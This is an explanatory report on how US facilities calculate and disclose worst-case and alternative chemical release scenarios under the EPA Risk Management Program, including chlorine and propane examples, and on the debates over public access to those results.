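For a toxic liquid, the operator looks up the pool's evaporation rate. If the 20,000-pound bromine tank is at a rural site, the generic table for dense gases gives a distance of 14 miles for a spill on open ground, 2.7 miles for one inside the dike and 0.6 miles for one inside the closed shed. The dike cuts the release rate by a factor of 32 but the distance only by a factor of five.

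The generic tables come in two versions, one for 10-minute releases and one for 60-minute releases. Operators use the 60-minute table for any pool that takes more than 10 minutes to evaporate, so the estimated distance jumps at that threshold. The hot acrylonitrile spill evaporates in 11 minutes, and at a rural site the 60-minute table gives a distance to the endpoint of 11 miles. If the same pool evaporated in 10 minutes, the 10-minute table would give 5.6 miles.

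Using separate tables for 10-minute and hour-long releases has a physical basis. In wind of 3.4 miles per hour, a 10-minute release makes a cloud little more than half a mile long, and clean air dilutes it from both ends as it drifts. An hour-long release makes a cloud several times longer, and its middle stays concentrated for a greater distance. But the actual distance would not suddenly double when a release lasts 11 minutes instead of 10, so an operator whose pool would evaporate in close to 10 minutes could reasonably prefer a model that accepts the actual duration.

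### An explosion of 50,000 pounds of propane

For a flammable substance, the operator calculates the distance from an exploding vapor cloud at which the blast's overpressure (pressure above normal) falls to 1 pound per square inch (psi). The EPA chose this level because it can partly demolish houses and shatter windows, and the falling debris and flying glass can seriously injure the people inside. Two other endpoints in the rule, for radiant heat and for the lowest concentration of vapor that will burn, apply only to alternative scenarios.

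The guidance estimates the distance by converting the vapor into an equivalent weight of TNT, for which engineers know how the blast weakens with distance. The equation is:

distance in miles = 0.0081 × [0.1 × weight of vapor in pounds × (heat of combustion of the substance ÷ heat of combustion of TNT)]^(1/3)

The 0.1 is the yield factor, the share of the vapor that the operator assumes takes part in the explosion. The rule requires a factor of 10 percent for any TNT-equivalent method. For a tank of 50,000 pounds of propane, the calculation runs as follows:

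1. Propane releases 46,333 kilojoules per kilogram when it burns, and the guidance uses 4,680 for TNT. Pound for pound, propane therefore has about 9.9 times the energy.
2. A tenth of 50,000 pounds is 5,000 pounds, which corresponds to about 49,500 pounds of TNT. The TNT weighs almost the same as the propane only because the yield factor and the energy ratio nearly cancel out.
3. The cube root of 49,500 is about 36.7. Multiplied by 0.0081, this gives 0.30 miles, or a little under 1,600 feet.

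The guidance's table for vapor cloud explosions also gives 0.3 miles for 25 tons of propane. A ton of chlorine released in open country therefore reaches ten times as far, and its circle covers a hundred times the area.

Because the equation takes a cube root, the distance is not very sensitive to the inputs. A yield factor of 20 percent would raise it only from 0.30 to about 0.37 miles. Doubling the distance would take eight times as much propane, and the table gives only 1 mile even for 2 million pounds. Halving the amount in the tank shortens the distance by about a fifth, so a propane company shortens its distance less by cutting its stock than a chlorine user does.

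The TNT equation does not include weather or terrain. It also centers the blast on the tank, although a real cloud could drift before it ignites. Operators may use other explosion models that account for the layout of the site, provided they keep the 1 psi endpoint and the prescribed quantity.

### Counting residents and other receptors

Sections 68.30 and 68.33 cover the people and natural areas inside a circle whose radius is the distance to endpoint. The operator can estimate the number of residents from census data without having to update the data or do a survey. If the circle cuts through a census tract, the easiest method is to multiply the tract's average population density by the area of the tract inside the circle. In the plan, the operator rounds the population estimate to two significant digits, so 1,260 people become 1,300.

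The one-ton chlorine container illustrates the density method, assuming 500 people per square mile around a rural site and 5,000 around an urban one. The rural circle covers 28 square miles and holds about 14,000 people. The urban circle covers 5.3 square miles but holds about 27,000. The propane tank's circle at the urban site would contain about 1,400 people.

The population count leaves out people who work, shop or study in the area but live elsewhere. The operator accounts for them by ticking boxes for the kinds of public receptor inside the circle: schools, homes, hospitals, prisons, recreation areas, and commercial, office or industrial areas. Receptors don't have to be listed individually, so the boxes don't show whether the circle contains one school or thirty. The operator also ticks boxes for environmental receptors, such as national and state parks, wildlife refuges and federal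 wilderness areas. Counting residents is a fairly natural choice for a worst case set in night-time weather, but it works much less well for a business district at noon.

The population figure counts everyone living inside a circle that covers every direction the wind might blow, so it is not a forecast of casualties. A gas cloud goes in one direction at a time, and a cloud 20 degrees wide would cross one-eighteenth of the circle. At the urban chlorine site, that would be about 1,500 people instead of 27,000, and many of them would be indoors or breathing concentrations close to the endpoint. The cloud's real width depends on the gas and the weather, and a dense gas can spread sideways considerably. The circle fits an explosion better because a blast wave travels in all directions.

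According to the EPA's general guidance, the circle shows the largest area that a catastrophic release might affect, not a zone in which the public would likely be in danger. The rule doesn't require operators to assess how likely or how severe the effects on any receptor would be.

### Tables, software and commercial models

The EPA's method is free and can be used without a computer. RMP*Comp, a program the EPA developed with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, automates the guidance's calculations. Because the program uses the same method as the tables, agreement between them does not confirm that either is right.

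Operators who want a different method can choose from many models. The model must be publicly or commercially available, or the company must be willing to share it with the agency that enforces the rule. Industry must recognize the model, and it must suit the chemical and the conditions. The operator must also keep the rule's definitions and fixed parameters. Commercial models can account for many more features of a site, but they may be expensive and need an expert to run them.

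The guidance compares its results for two toxic releases with those of two models: ALOHA (Areal Locations of Hazardous Atmospheres), which is widely used, and WHAZAN, a hazard analysis system from the World Bank. All three methods used the same assumptions about the weather and the release.

| Release | EPA tables | ALOHA | WHAZAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide gas, 1,000 pounds per minute, rural site | 3.6 miles | 2.2 miles | 2.7 miles |
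| Acrylonitrile evaporating from a pool, 307 pounds per minute, urban site | 2.9 miles | 1.3 miles | 1.0 mile |

The tables give the longest distance for both releases, as the EPA intended. It expects its simple method to overestimate distances in most cases, but not all. The two models give different distances, and the model with the longer distance for one release has the shorter distance for the other. For the acrylonitrile spill, the circle based on the tables' distance has more than eight times the area of the circle based on WHAZAN's, so the population counts could differ by a similar factor.

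Two examples can't establish how large the gap usually is, and the comparison doesn't reveal which method is closest to the truth. The EPA acknowledges that most models lack verification against experimental data. (Field trials exist for some gases, mostly at shorter distances.)

An operator's choice of model can decide whether a process qualifies for Program 1. If the nearest home to the ethylene oxide tank were 3 miles away, the tables would rule out Program 1, while ALOHA and WHAZAN would both allow it if the process met the other conditions. The rule specifies the weather precisely, but an operator can change the result more by choosing a different model than by using local weather records. This freedom to choose is probably the weakest part of the attempt to make worst cases comparable. The EPA accepted it so that companies with better information about their sites could use that information.

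### Why results beyond 6 to 10 miles are very coarse

The guidance's tables stop at 25 miles, and an operator who calculates a longer distance reports 25 miles. The EPA regards any distance beyond about 6 to 10 miles as a very coarse estimate, because almost no measurements from experiments or accidents exist at 25 miles and most of the data come from well under 10.

The calculation also assumes that wind speed, stability and terrain stay the same throughout, which becomes less realistic with distance. At 3.4 miles per hour, the gas takes nearly an hour to travel 3 miles, about three hours to travel 10, and more than seven to travel 25. Over seven hours, the wind is likely to change, and the sun may rise and start to mix the air.

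As the EPA described it in 2009, the ALOHA model reports any distance above 6 miles only as "greater than 6 miles", but the online filing system accepts only numbers. The EPA advises operators to consider another model if the distance would normally be much longer than 6 miles. Otherwise, they should be ready to explain the difference, which they can do in the plan's executive summary.

An operator who enters 6 miles can make a release look much smaller than the EPA's tables would. For a vessel holding 50,000 pounds of chlorine at a rural site, the table lists a distance of 14 miles. A circle with a radius of 6 miles has less than a fifth of the area of one with a radius of 14 miles, and someone who saw only the number 6 couldn't tell that the model had cut the distance off there.

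The 25-mile limit has a similar effect on the largest stocks, where it removes an incentive to store less. The rural distance for chlorine reaches 25 miles with a vessel of about 150,000 pounds. A company that replaced a 300,000-pound vessel with one of half that size would still report 25 miles and the same population, although a real release could be far smaller.

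## Choosing and calculating the alternative release

For the alternative release, the operator first chooses an accident, then works out a release rate, a distance to endpoint and a population, as for the worst case. Section 68.28 of the rule (reproduced on FindLaw) requires a scenario that is more likely than the worst case and reaches an endpoint offsite, unless no such scenario exists. The section doesn't fix the release's duration or quantity. The EPA's *Calculating release rates and quantities for alternative release scenarios* allows any technically sound method for calculating the release rate.

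### Choosing the accident

The rule lists five kinds of event for operators to consider where they apply:

- a transfer hose splits or suddenly comes loose;
- process piping leaks at a flange, joint, weld, valve or drain;
- a vessel or pump cracks, or one of its seals, drains or plugs fails;
- a vessel overfills and spills, or builds up too much pressure and vents through a relief valve or rupture disk;
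- a shipping container breaks or suffers a puncture during handling.

The EPA's *Criteria for selecting alternative release scenarios* allows the operator to choose something else, but requires the operator to consider the site's five-year accident history and its hazard review. The hazard review is the plant's own study of what could go wrong, which Program 2 and 3 processes already need as part of their prevention program. The scenario doesn't have to match either source, so a plant whose hose split last year may still choose a leaking valve.

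The EPA's 2009 guidance suggests several ways to choose a scenario. The operator can start with the worst case and apply the site's active mitigation to it, take a failure from the hazard review, or reuse a real accident from the site's history. A site without a full hazard analysis can review its operations for possible failures. The guidance also recommends thinking about unusual situations such as start-up and shutdown.

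### Typical weather

The operator may assume weather that is typical of the site. The EPA's tables for alternative releases use a wind of 3 meters per second (6.7 miles per hour) and class D (neutral) atmospheric stability, which is common on cloudy or breezy days. If those conditions don't suit the site, the EPA advises using another method. An operator who runs a model can also use average temperatures and the actual height of the release, such as the top of a vent stack, although the tables still assume ground level. The toxic endpoints and the choice between urban and rural terrain are the same as in the worst case.

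For a spilled liquid, the stronger wind dilutes the vapor faster but also makes the pool evaporate faster, so the wind factor rises from 1.4 in the worst-case equation to 2.4. In one of the guidance's examples, a broken valve leaves a hole of 5 square inches in a tank of allyl alcohol. The liquid pours out at 983 pounds per minute, and it takes 10 minutes to stop the leak. The resulting pool of 9,830 pounds evaporates at only 63 pounds per minute, and at a rural site the distance to the endpoint is 0.4 miles.

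### A leak from the one-ton chlorine container

For gas escaping through a hole in a pressurized tank, the guidance gives this equation:

release rate = hole area × tank pressure × gas factor ÷ √temperature

The area is in square inches, the pressure in pounds per square inch absolute (psia), and the temperature in kelvins. Each substance has a constant gas factor, which reflects its molecular weight and how it flows through an opening. The equation assumes choked flow, the fastest rate at which gas can pass through the hole. The result is the initial release rate, which overstates the average rate if the pressure then falls.

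Becker (2025), in *CalARP Offsite Consequence Analysis*, a training course on California's version of the program, used the equation for a chlorine leak through a hole 5/16 of an inch across. The same leak from the water plant's one-ton container works out as follows:

1. The hole has a radius of 0.156 inches and therefore an area of about 0.077 square inches.
2. The gauge pressure is 150 pounds per square inch. Adding 14.7 for the atmosphere gives 164.7 psia. (This is rather high for chlorine at 25 °C, so the result errs on the high side.)
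3. The temperature is 298 kelvins, and its square root is about 17.3.
4. The gas factor for chlorine is 29. The release rate is 0.077 × 164.7 × 29 ÷ 17.3, or about 21 pounds per minute.

Becker's slides give 6.64 pounds per minute because their area of 0.024 square inches leaves out π. This error would halve the rural distance in the EPA's table, from 0.2 to 0.1 miles.

At 21 pounds per minute, the container would empty in about an hour and a half. The closest row in the alternative chlorine table is 20 pounds per minute. The population figures below use the same densities as before.

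| One-ton chlorine container | Worst case | Alternative release |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Everything escapes in 10 minutes | Gas leaks through a 5/16-inch hole |
| Release rate (pounds per minute) | 200 | 21 |
| Weather | 1.5 meters per second, class F | 3 meters per second, class D |
| Rural distance (miles) | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Urban distance (miles) | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Residents in the rural circle | 14,000 | 60 |
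| Residents in the urban circle | 27,000 | 160 |

The weather accounts for more of the difference than the size of the leak does. If the container lost everything in 10 minutes in typical weather, the rural distance would be 0.6 miles, a fifth of the worst-case figure. Replacing that loss with the small leak shortens the distance only by another factor of three, to 0.2 miles. An operator can therefore report a far smaller circle by changing only the assumed weather.

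### How the result changes with the hole

The release rate is proportional to the area of the hole, so doubling the diameter quadruples the rate. Distance grows roughly with the square root of the rate, so it is roughly proportional to the diameter. A 5/8-inch hole releases 85 pounds of chlorine per minute, which reaches 0.4 miles at the rural site, twice as far as the release from the 5/16-inch hole. The guidance suggests basing the hole size on something physical, such as the opening left if a valve or pipe sheared off.

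The release rate can depend even more on the hole's position than on its size. The calculation above assumes that the hole is well above the liquid, so only gas escapes. If the hole is below the surface, the pressure drives out liquid chlorine, which is much denser than the gas and turns to vapor as it escapes. The guidance's separate equation for this case gives roughly 300 pounds per minute for the same 5/16-inch hole, about 14 times the rate for gas, with liquid chlorine at about 97 pounds per cubic foot and a foot of liquid above the hole.

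At that rate, the container would be empty in about seven minutes. The guidance spreads a release that lasts less than 10 minutes over a full 10 minutes, which lowers the rate to 200 pounds per minute, the same as in the worst case. A puncture no wider than a pencil could therefore produce the worst-case release rate, and the two scenarios would differ only in the weather.

### Credit for shutoff valves and scrubbers

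In an alternative scenario, operators may count active as well as passive mitigation, provided the equipment would withstand the event that caused the release and still work. Operators can apply this condition more easily here than in the worst case because they have chosen a particular event. A split hose is unlikely to disable a scrubber on the other side of a wall, but an explosion might, and so might a power failure if the scrubber's fans have no backup supply.

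Some equipment shortens the release. In one of the guidance's examples, a hose on a bromine system fails and releases 330 pounds per minute, but an automatic valve closes within 30 seconds, so only 165 pounds escape. For a gas, the operator divides the total from such a short release by 10 to get a rate for the tables. If a valve stopped the liquid chlorine leak after one minute, about 300 pounds would escape. The rate would be 30 pounds per minute, and the rural distance would be 0.3 miles instead of 0.6.

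Beyond 10 minutes, the distance in the chlorine table does not depend on how long the release lasts, so a valve that takes longer than that to close does not reduce the distance. The operator must be able to substantiate the closing time. The consultancy SCS Engineers reports much debate over how long it takes to stop a release at an ammonia plant.

Other equipment removes some of the chemical before it reaches the air. The operator multiplies the release rate by the fraction that gets through:

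reduced rate = (1 − fraction removed) × original rate

The fraction of a release that mitigation removes can come from tests, the manufacturer's specifications or past experience. In the guidance's example, water sprays remove 90 percent of a hydrogen fluoride leak, cutting the release rate from 660 to 66 pounds per minute. The operator also has to consider the release in the minutes before the sprays start and report whichever phase reaches farther.

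The table below applies the same 90 percent to a scrubber that treats the air from the water plant's chlorine room. All distances are for typical weather. Where the chlorine table shows less than 0.1 miles, the operator reports 0.1 miles.

| Scenario for the one-ton container | Release rate (pounds per minute) | Rural distance (miles) | Urban distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas through a 1/8-inch hole | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
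| Gas through a 5/16-inch hole | 21 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gas through a 5/8-inch hole | 85 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Liquid through a 5/16-inch hole | 200 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gas through a 5/16-inch hole, with the scrubber | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole container in 10 minutes, with the scrubber | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The last row applies active mitigation to the worst case, as the guidance suggests. Its distances are the same as those for the small leak without a scrubber, so a reader could not tell from the filed distance alone whether the scenario was a minor leak or a ruptured container.

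### The EPA's tables may understate these distances

The EPA's own tables tended to give longer distances than two other models, ALOHA and WHAZAN, in its worst-case comparisons, but shorter ones in its two comparisons for alternative releases.

| Release | EPA tables | ALOHA | WHAZAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas, 500 pounds per minute, urban site | 0.4 miles | 3.0 miles | 3.2 miles |
| Allyl alcohol evaporating from a pool, 63 pounds per minute, rural site | 0.4 miles | 0.7 miles | 0.5 miles |

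All three methods used the same assumptions, but for chlorine the two models give distances more than seven times as long as the EPA table does. At 5,000 people per square mile, the circle based on the EPA table would contain about 2,500 residents, and the one based on ALOHA about 140,000.

The gap seems to come from the special chlorine table. The guidance's generic table for dense gases would give 2.9 miles for a 10-minute release, close to the results of both models. The chlorine table uses more realistic assumptions and may well be more accurate, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that. The 0.2 miles for the small leak is therefore much less certain than it looks, and an operator can change the result more by switching methods than by choosing a different hole size.

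### Fires and explosions

For a flammable substance, the alternative release can be a fire instead of an explosion, so the rule adds two endpoints to the blast pressure of 1 psi. One is radiant heat of 5 kilowatts per square meter for 40 seconds, enough to cause second-degree burns. The other is the lower flammability limit, the lowest concentration of vapor in air that will burn. If a drifting cloud ignites, it can seriously burn anyone in the area where the vapor has reached that concentration.

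The guidance has a method for each of the main possibilities:

| Event | Example | Endpoint | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor cloud fire | Ethylene leaks at 3,900 pounds per minute at a rural site | Lower flammability limit | 0.2 miles |
| Pool fire | 15,000 pounds of ethyl ether burn in a pool of 10,400 square feet | Radiant heat | 440 feet |
| Fireball | A fire bursts a tank of 50,000 pounds of propane | Radiant heat | 0.3 miles |
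| Vapor cloud explosion | The same propane tank ruptures, and 38,000 pounds form a cloud | 1 psi | 0.2 miles |

For the pool fire, the distance in feet is a factor for the substance multiplied by the square root of the pool's area. For ethyl ether the factor is 4.3, so the distance is 4.3 × √10,400, or about 440 feet.

The guidance calculates the alternative propane explosion with the worst-case method but milder inputs. About 38 percent of the liquid flashes into vapor when the tank breaks, and the guidance doubles that share to allow for spray. It also lowers the yield factor from 10 percent to 3 percent, a figure based on past explosions. Together with rounding, these changes shorten the distance only from 0.3 to 0.2 miles.

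A fireball lasts much less than 40 seconds, so the operator uses an equivalent dose of heat, calculated as the intensity to the power of 4/3, multiplied by the time. For the propane fireball, which lasts about 13 seconds, the equivalent intensity is about 12 kilowatts per square meter. The fireball's distance of 0.3 miles is the same as that of the worst-case explosion from the same tank, so a propane company that chose it would report the same distance for both scenarios. The guidance describes such fireballs as unlikely, but allows them if the operator thinks one is possible at the site. It has no method for jet fires, in which gas burns as it shoots from a hole, so the operator would need another model for those.

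### What "more likely" means without a probability

An operator can usually argue that a leak is more likely than the worst case without estimating how often either would happen. Hoses, valves and seals fail more often than whole vessels, and typical weather is by definition more common than worst-case weather. The argument is strongest for a release from the site's own accident history, since it has happened there at least once in five years.

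A scenario can meet this condition and still be extremely unlikely. Suppose a container ruptures once in 100,000 years on average and the scrubber works nine times out of ten. A rupture with the scrubber working is nine times as likely as one with the scrubber failed, so it meets the condition, but it would still happen less than once in 100,000 years. Another plant might choose a leak that it expects once a decade, and both plants would report their choice as an alternative release scenario.

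The condition also doesn't require the operator to choose the most likely release or the most harmful of the likely ones. Small leaks are generally more common than large ones, so choosing a likelier accident usually gives a shorter distance to the endpoint. Under the rule, the operator may choose anything from a leak that barely crosses the fence to an accident just short of the worst case. In its general guidance, the EPA says the scenario should be reasonable and describes the results as a basis for discussion, not as predictions.

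### Can an operator simply choose a mild scenario?

An operator who wants to look safe has a reason to pick a small leak. The main obstacle is the requirement that the release reach an endpoint offsite, which rules out more small leaks at larger sites. If a chlorine tank stands half a mile inside the boundary of a large rural plant, the leak must be at least 100 pounds per minute to reach the boundary, according to the EPA's table. At a small waterworks with a fence 300 feet from the container, any leak meets the requirement under the table, because the shortest distance an operator can report is 0.1 miles, or 528 feet.

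Active mitigation weakens the requirement further. The EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* covers a wastewater plant whose scrubber is designed to keep any chlorine release from reaching the endpoint offsite. If no scenario reaches the endpoint offsite once the plant takes credit for the scrubber, the operator must still analyze and document one, but its endpoint may lie within the site. Yet a leak while the scrubber is out of service might well reach the neighbors, and might also be more likely than the loss of a whole container. The rule lets the operator take credit for the scrubber but doesn't require it, so the operator can decide whether the neighbors see that scenario.

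California closes part of this gap. According to Becker, the state requires the alternative release to reach a public receptor, unless no such scenario exists, and also tells operators to consider accidents elsewhere in related industries. A leak that crosses the fence into an empty field would not be enough if a larger leak could reach a house. Local regulators can also narrow the choice. In 1998, Contra Costa County, California, issued guidance recommending settings for dispersion models where neither the EPA nor the state had given any.

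Section 68.39 requires every operator to keep a record of the scenarios it identified, the assumptions behind them and its reasons for choosing the one it reported. The record must also cover the quantity, rate and duration of the release, the method used to calculate the distance, and the population data. The operator keeps the record at the site for five years. The plan filed with the EPA is less detailed, giving only the type of event, such as a pipe leak or an overfilled vessel, the results, and the mitigation the operator took into account. Someone who has only the plan can see that the water plant assumed a leak of 21 pounds per minute, but not why it assumed a 5/16-inch hole.

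An inspector can ask for the reasons but may not be able to judge them well. One consultancy, SCS Engineers, thinks inspectors are probably not much more fluent in dispersion modeling than the people who run the plants. Becker describes a review of 41 plans by Los Angeles County's fire department, which found that most of the analyses did not record which census year their population figures came from. Two that did, from December 2023 and March 2024, had used the 2010 census. An inspector can find faults like these without deciding whether the operator should have assumed a larger hole.

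The objection therefore largely holds for small sites and for sites that rely on active mitigation. An operator must document its reasons for choosing a mild scenario, but section 68.28 does not require a more severe one if those reasons are sound. The operator gains little legally by understating the release, because the alternative scenario does not affect the Program level. The benefit is mostly to its reputation, and the same plan also includes the worst-case distance, which the operator can't choose as freely.

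## What the results are used for and who may see them

Only the worst-case result has a direct legal effect. It helps determine whether a process qualifies for Program 1, the tier with the lightest duties. The EPA wanted emergency planners and the public to use both results, but a 1999 law restricts who may see them. The dispute over access continues in the changes the EPA proposed in 2026.

### Screening processes for Program 1

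Suppose an aerosol factory keeps 50,000 pounds of propane in one tank as a propellant. The worst-case explosion would reach 0.30 miles, so a house 0.25 miles away rules out Program 1. If the factory kept slightly less than 30,000 pounds in the tank, the EPA's equation would give a distance below 0.25 miles. If the process also met the other two conditions for Program 1, the factory would no longer have to analyze an alternative scenario or run a formal prevention program for it.

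The factory could get the same result without storing less propane by keeping it in two separate tanks of 25,000 pounds each. The worst-case distance would be 0.24 miles, because the rule counts only one vessel. Using smaller vessels therefore improves the screening result as much as reducing the stock. Separate tanks may still make the site safer if one can fail without the other, but they do little if a fire would reach both.

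Passing is rarely so easy with toxic gases. A rural water plant with one-ton chlorine containers would pass only if there were no home, school or park within 3.0 miles.

Beyond this test, neither result can stop a plant from operating or force it to store less, because the rule sets no maximum distance or population. The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999), a guide written under an agreement with the EPA, explains that the worst case would make a poor safety standard because it measures hazard (the capacity to cause harm) and leaves out risk (the probability of harm). A safe process and an unsafe one have similar worst cases if they use the same chemical in the same quantity.

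### Planning for emergencies

The EPA's guidance urges communities not to base emergency plans on worst-case distances and points them to the alternative scenario. The National Safety Council likewise calls the alternative scenario more realistic and useful for planning. The Council sees the worst case as a way to make people aware of a hazard and motivate the facility to reduce it. Tim Gablehouse, a member of a local emergency planning committee in Colorado, told the Council that worst cases should not be the focus of public discussion but should lead on to prevention and emergency response.

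The urban water plant shows why planners need a scenario other than the worst case. Its worst-case circle contains about 27,000 people, but a real cloud would cross only part of it, so a plan to evacuate everyone would move many people who were not in danger. The leak the plant chose as its alternative release would reach about 160 people within 0.1 miles, and firefighters could warn them door to door.

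But a planner who prepared only for those 160 people would be relying on the operator's choice of leak. Liquid chlorine escaping through the same hole would reach 0.3 miles and about 1,400 people. The operator must keep a record of the other scenarios it considered, so the planner would do better to ask about them and prepare for several sizes of release.

Some areas may have no active local emergency planning committee to ask. Federal law makes these committees responsible for writing a response plan and reviewing it every year. A 2023 survey that the EPA cites in its 2026 proposal counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, nearly a third of the total.

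### What a facility files and when it must revise it

Under section 68.165 of the rule, the EPA collects up to fourteen items of data on each scenario. For the urban water plant, with no mitigation, they might look like this:

| Item | Worst case | Alternative release |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Chlorine | Chlorine |
| Percentage by weight, if in a liquid mixture (toxics only) | Not a mixture | Not a mixture |
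| Physical state (toxics only) | Gas liquefied under pressure | Gas liquefied under pressure |
| Basis of results, including the name of any model | EPA tables | EPA tables |
| Type of scenario | Toxic gas release | Toxic gas release |
| Quantity released | 2,000 pounds | 2,000 pounds |
| Release rate | 200 pounds per minute | 21 pounds per minute |
| Duration | 10 minutes | About 95 minutes |
| Wind speed and stability (toxics only) | 1.5 meters per second, class F | 3 meters per second, class D |
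| Topography (toxics only) | Urban | Urban |
| Distance to endpoint | 1.3 miles | 0.1 miles |
| Public and environmental receptors | Homes, schools, hospitals, offices, parks | Homes, offices |
| Passive mitigation | None | None |
| Active mitigation | Does not apply | None |

These items are enough to check the distance against the EPA's tables. The model's name can also help a reader recognize a distance that ALOHA cut off at 6 miles.

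Operators must update the analysis every five years. Under section 68.36, they must also revise it and file a corrected plan within six months of any change at the site that could reasonably double or halve the distance to the endpoint. If the water plant replaced its one-ton containers with 150-pound cylinders, its worst-case distance would fall from 1.3 to about 0.35 miles, so it would have to revise its analysis.

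New housing nearby doesn't trigger this deadline, because it changes the population inside the circle but not the distance. The population figure in a plan can therefore leave out up to five years of new housing, in addition to any built between the census and the plan. The exception is a Program 1 process, which becomes ineligible for Program 1 if even one house is built inside its worst-case circle. The operator must then meet the requirements of a higher program level and update the plan.

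### Why the scenarios are not on the internet

The EPA originally intended to publish the risk management plans online, including the release scenarios. Security officials objected that a national database would help terrorists choose targets. The National Safety Council reported that by May 1999 the EPA had agreed not to post the scenario data but still planned to send out paper copies on request. The EPA had not decided how to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. The compromise therefore did not prevent someone who obtained the data from posting it online.

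Congress limited access to offsite consequence information through the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which President Clinton signed on August 5, 1999. The Act ordered the government to assess the security risk of posting the information online and the safety benefit of letting the public see it, and then to base rules on access on those assessments. It also required facilities that had filed plans to hold a public meeting by February 5, 2000, a provision that FindLaw's *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* called a surprise.

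The Act's title mentions "fuels" because Congress also removed flammable fuels from the program where a facility uses them as fuel or a retailer sells them as fuel (EPA fact sheet on the Act, 1999). Propane distributors and users had made up 44 percent of the 66,000 facilities that the EPA expected to regulate. The exemption probably explains much of the gap between that forecast and the roughly 15,000 facilities that had filed scenario data by April 2000.

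In the security assessment it completed on April 18, 2000, the Department of Justice (2000) called the risk that terrorists would try to cause an industrial chemical release "both real and credible". It said the scenario data would add to this risk by providing "one-stop shopping" for targets. Putting the data online posed the greatest danger because people could read it anonymously. The department also warned against handing out copies that someone could easily convert and post.

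The EPA's assessment found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents, and that people respond more to interpreted information than to raw data. On April 27, 2000, the EPA and Department of Justice proposed access rules based on the two assessments. They published the final version, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), on August 4.

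### Reading rooms and other ways to see a scenario

A fact sheet by the EPA and Department of Justice, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), describes several ways for the public to get at the information:

| Route | What a person can learn | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reading room | Scenario data for up to 10 facilities a month anywhere in the country | Government photo ID, a signed statement and no photocopies |
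| The same reading room, for local facilities | Scenario data for every facility in the area of the person's local planning committee, or whose circle extends into it | Proof of where the person lives or works |
| State or local agency | Scenario data for local facilities | The agency may offer this but doesn't have to |
| Address look-up system | Whether an address might lie inside any facility's circle | No facility names or distances |
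| The facility | Whatever it chooses to disclose | Entirely voluntary |

Visitors to a reading room may take handwritten notes. Local officials may share the facts in a scenario, but not in the format of the plan or the EPA's database. For example, a fire chief can tell a public meeting that a worst case reaches 1.3 miles, but can't hand out the pages that contain the figure.

These limits let people look up a few facilities easily but make it very hard to assemble a national list. At 10 facilities a month, one person would need about 96 years to see the scenarios for all 11,500 sites now in the program. The limits therefore address the Department of Justice's main concern without keeping people from learning about a plant near them.

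In practice, the arrangement works less well for that person. The EPA counts 55 reading rooms across the United States and its territories, and it acknowledges in its 2026 proposal that they are generally far from the communities near the plants. The proposal gives the limit for each visitor as 10 facilities a year, whereas the fact sheet gives it as 10 per calendar month. The access rules, reproduced in the eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), remain in force.

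### The public data tool and its removal

The 1999 Act covers only the offsite consequence information, but for years the EPA restricted access to its whole database of plans, including accident histories and other parts that Congress had left open. Since 2017, the agency has changed its position on access to those parts with each administration.

The 2017 amendments required facilities to give chemical hazard information within 45 days to anyone who asked. The EPA withdrew this requirement in 2019 because it decided that the earlier rule had given too little weight to security. *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, quotes the agency's concern that the information "could assist terrorists in selecting targets". The EPA kept the requirement that facilities hold a public meeting after a serious accident.

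The 2024 rule brought back the duty to answer requests, but only from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the facility. They can ask for the names of the regulated substances, safety data sheets, the accident history and emergency information, but not the release scenarios. Facilities must also offer the information in more than one language and keep a record for five years of who asked. They have until May 10, 2027 to comply.

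The EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of worst-case distances for toxic substances fall within it. The worst-case results thus also became the basis for deciding who counts as a neighbor. The six-mile limit left out some people who live inside the circles of the remaining 10 percent. The 90 percent figure may be a little high, because it could include distances that ALOHA cut off.

At about the same time, the EPA itself put much of the information online. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), an alliance of labor, environmental and public health groups, says the agency launched its public data tool on March 1, 2024. The tool had a map and listed each facility's address, chemicals, Program level and accident history. It left out the offsite consequence information and any ranking based on it.

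On January 30, 2025, industry associations asked the EPA to shut the tool down immediately. The EPA took it offline late on Friday, April 18, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). On April 24, the Coalition asked the agency to restore it, arguing that the tool contained no security-sensitive information and that the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to post records in high demand.

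Facility locations were soon online again. On September 18, 2025, the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters announced in *Chemical Incident Tracker updated after EPA deletes data* that its own map now showed users how close they live to facilities in the program. This weakens the security case for keeping the EPA's tool offline. It also supports the Department of Justice's 2000 warning, because the government can't take back data once others have copies.

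### What the 2026 proposal would change

The EPA now proposes that facilities no longer have to answer requests for information, which the agency would instead provide through its data tool. The regulation would require the tool to contain substance names, safety data sheets, accident histories, emergency response information and scheduled exercises. Users could search by county or facility name, but there would be no map. The proposal would also drop the requirements on languages, record-keeping and telling the public that information is available. The EPA estimates that the changes to information access would save about $12.7 million a year.

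Most residents would probably find a working website easier than writing to a company and waiting up to 45 days. They wouldn't have to know that a facility exists before asking about it, or prove a connection to the area. Without a map, though, someone near a county line might search only their own county and miss a plant a mile away in the next one.

The EPA also asked for comments on two alternatives. It could keep the tool without writing it into the regulation, which would let a later administration remove it without a new rule. Or it could take the tool offline permanently, although the agency acknowledged in 2022 that withholding the data might violate the Freedom of Information Act. None of the options would put the release scenarios online, because the 1999 Act applies to them. The Office of Management and Budget lists the rule as still at the proposal stage.

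### Does disclosure prevent accidents or help attackers?

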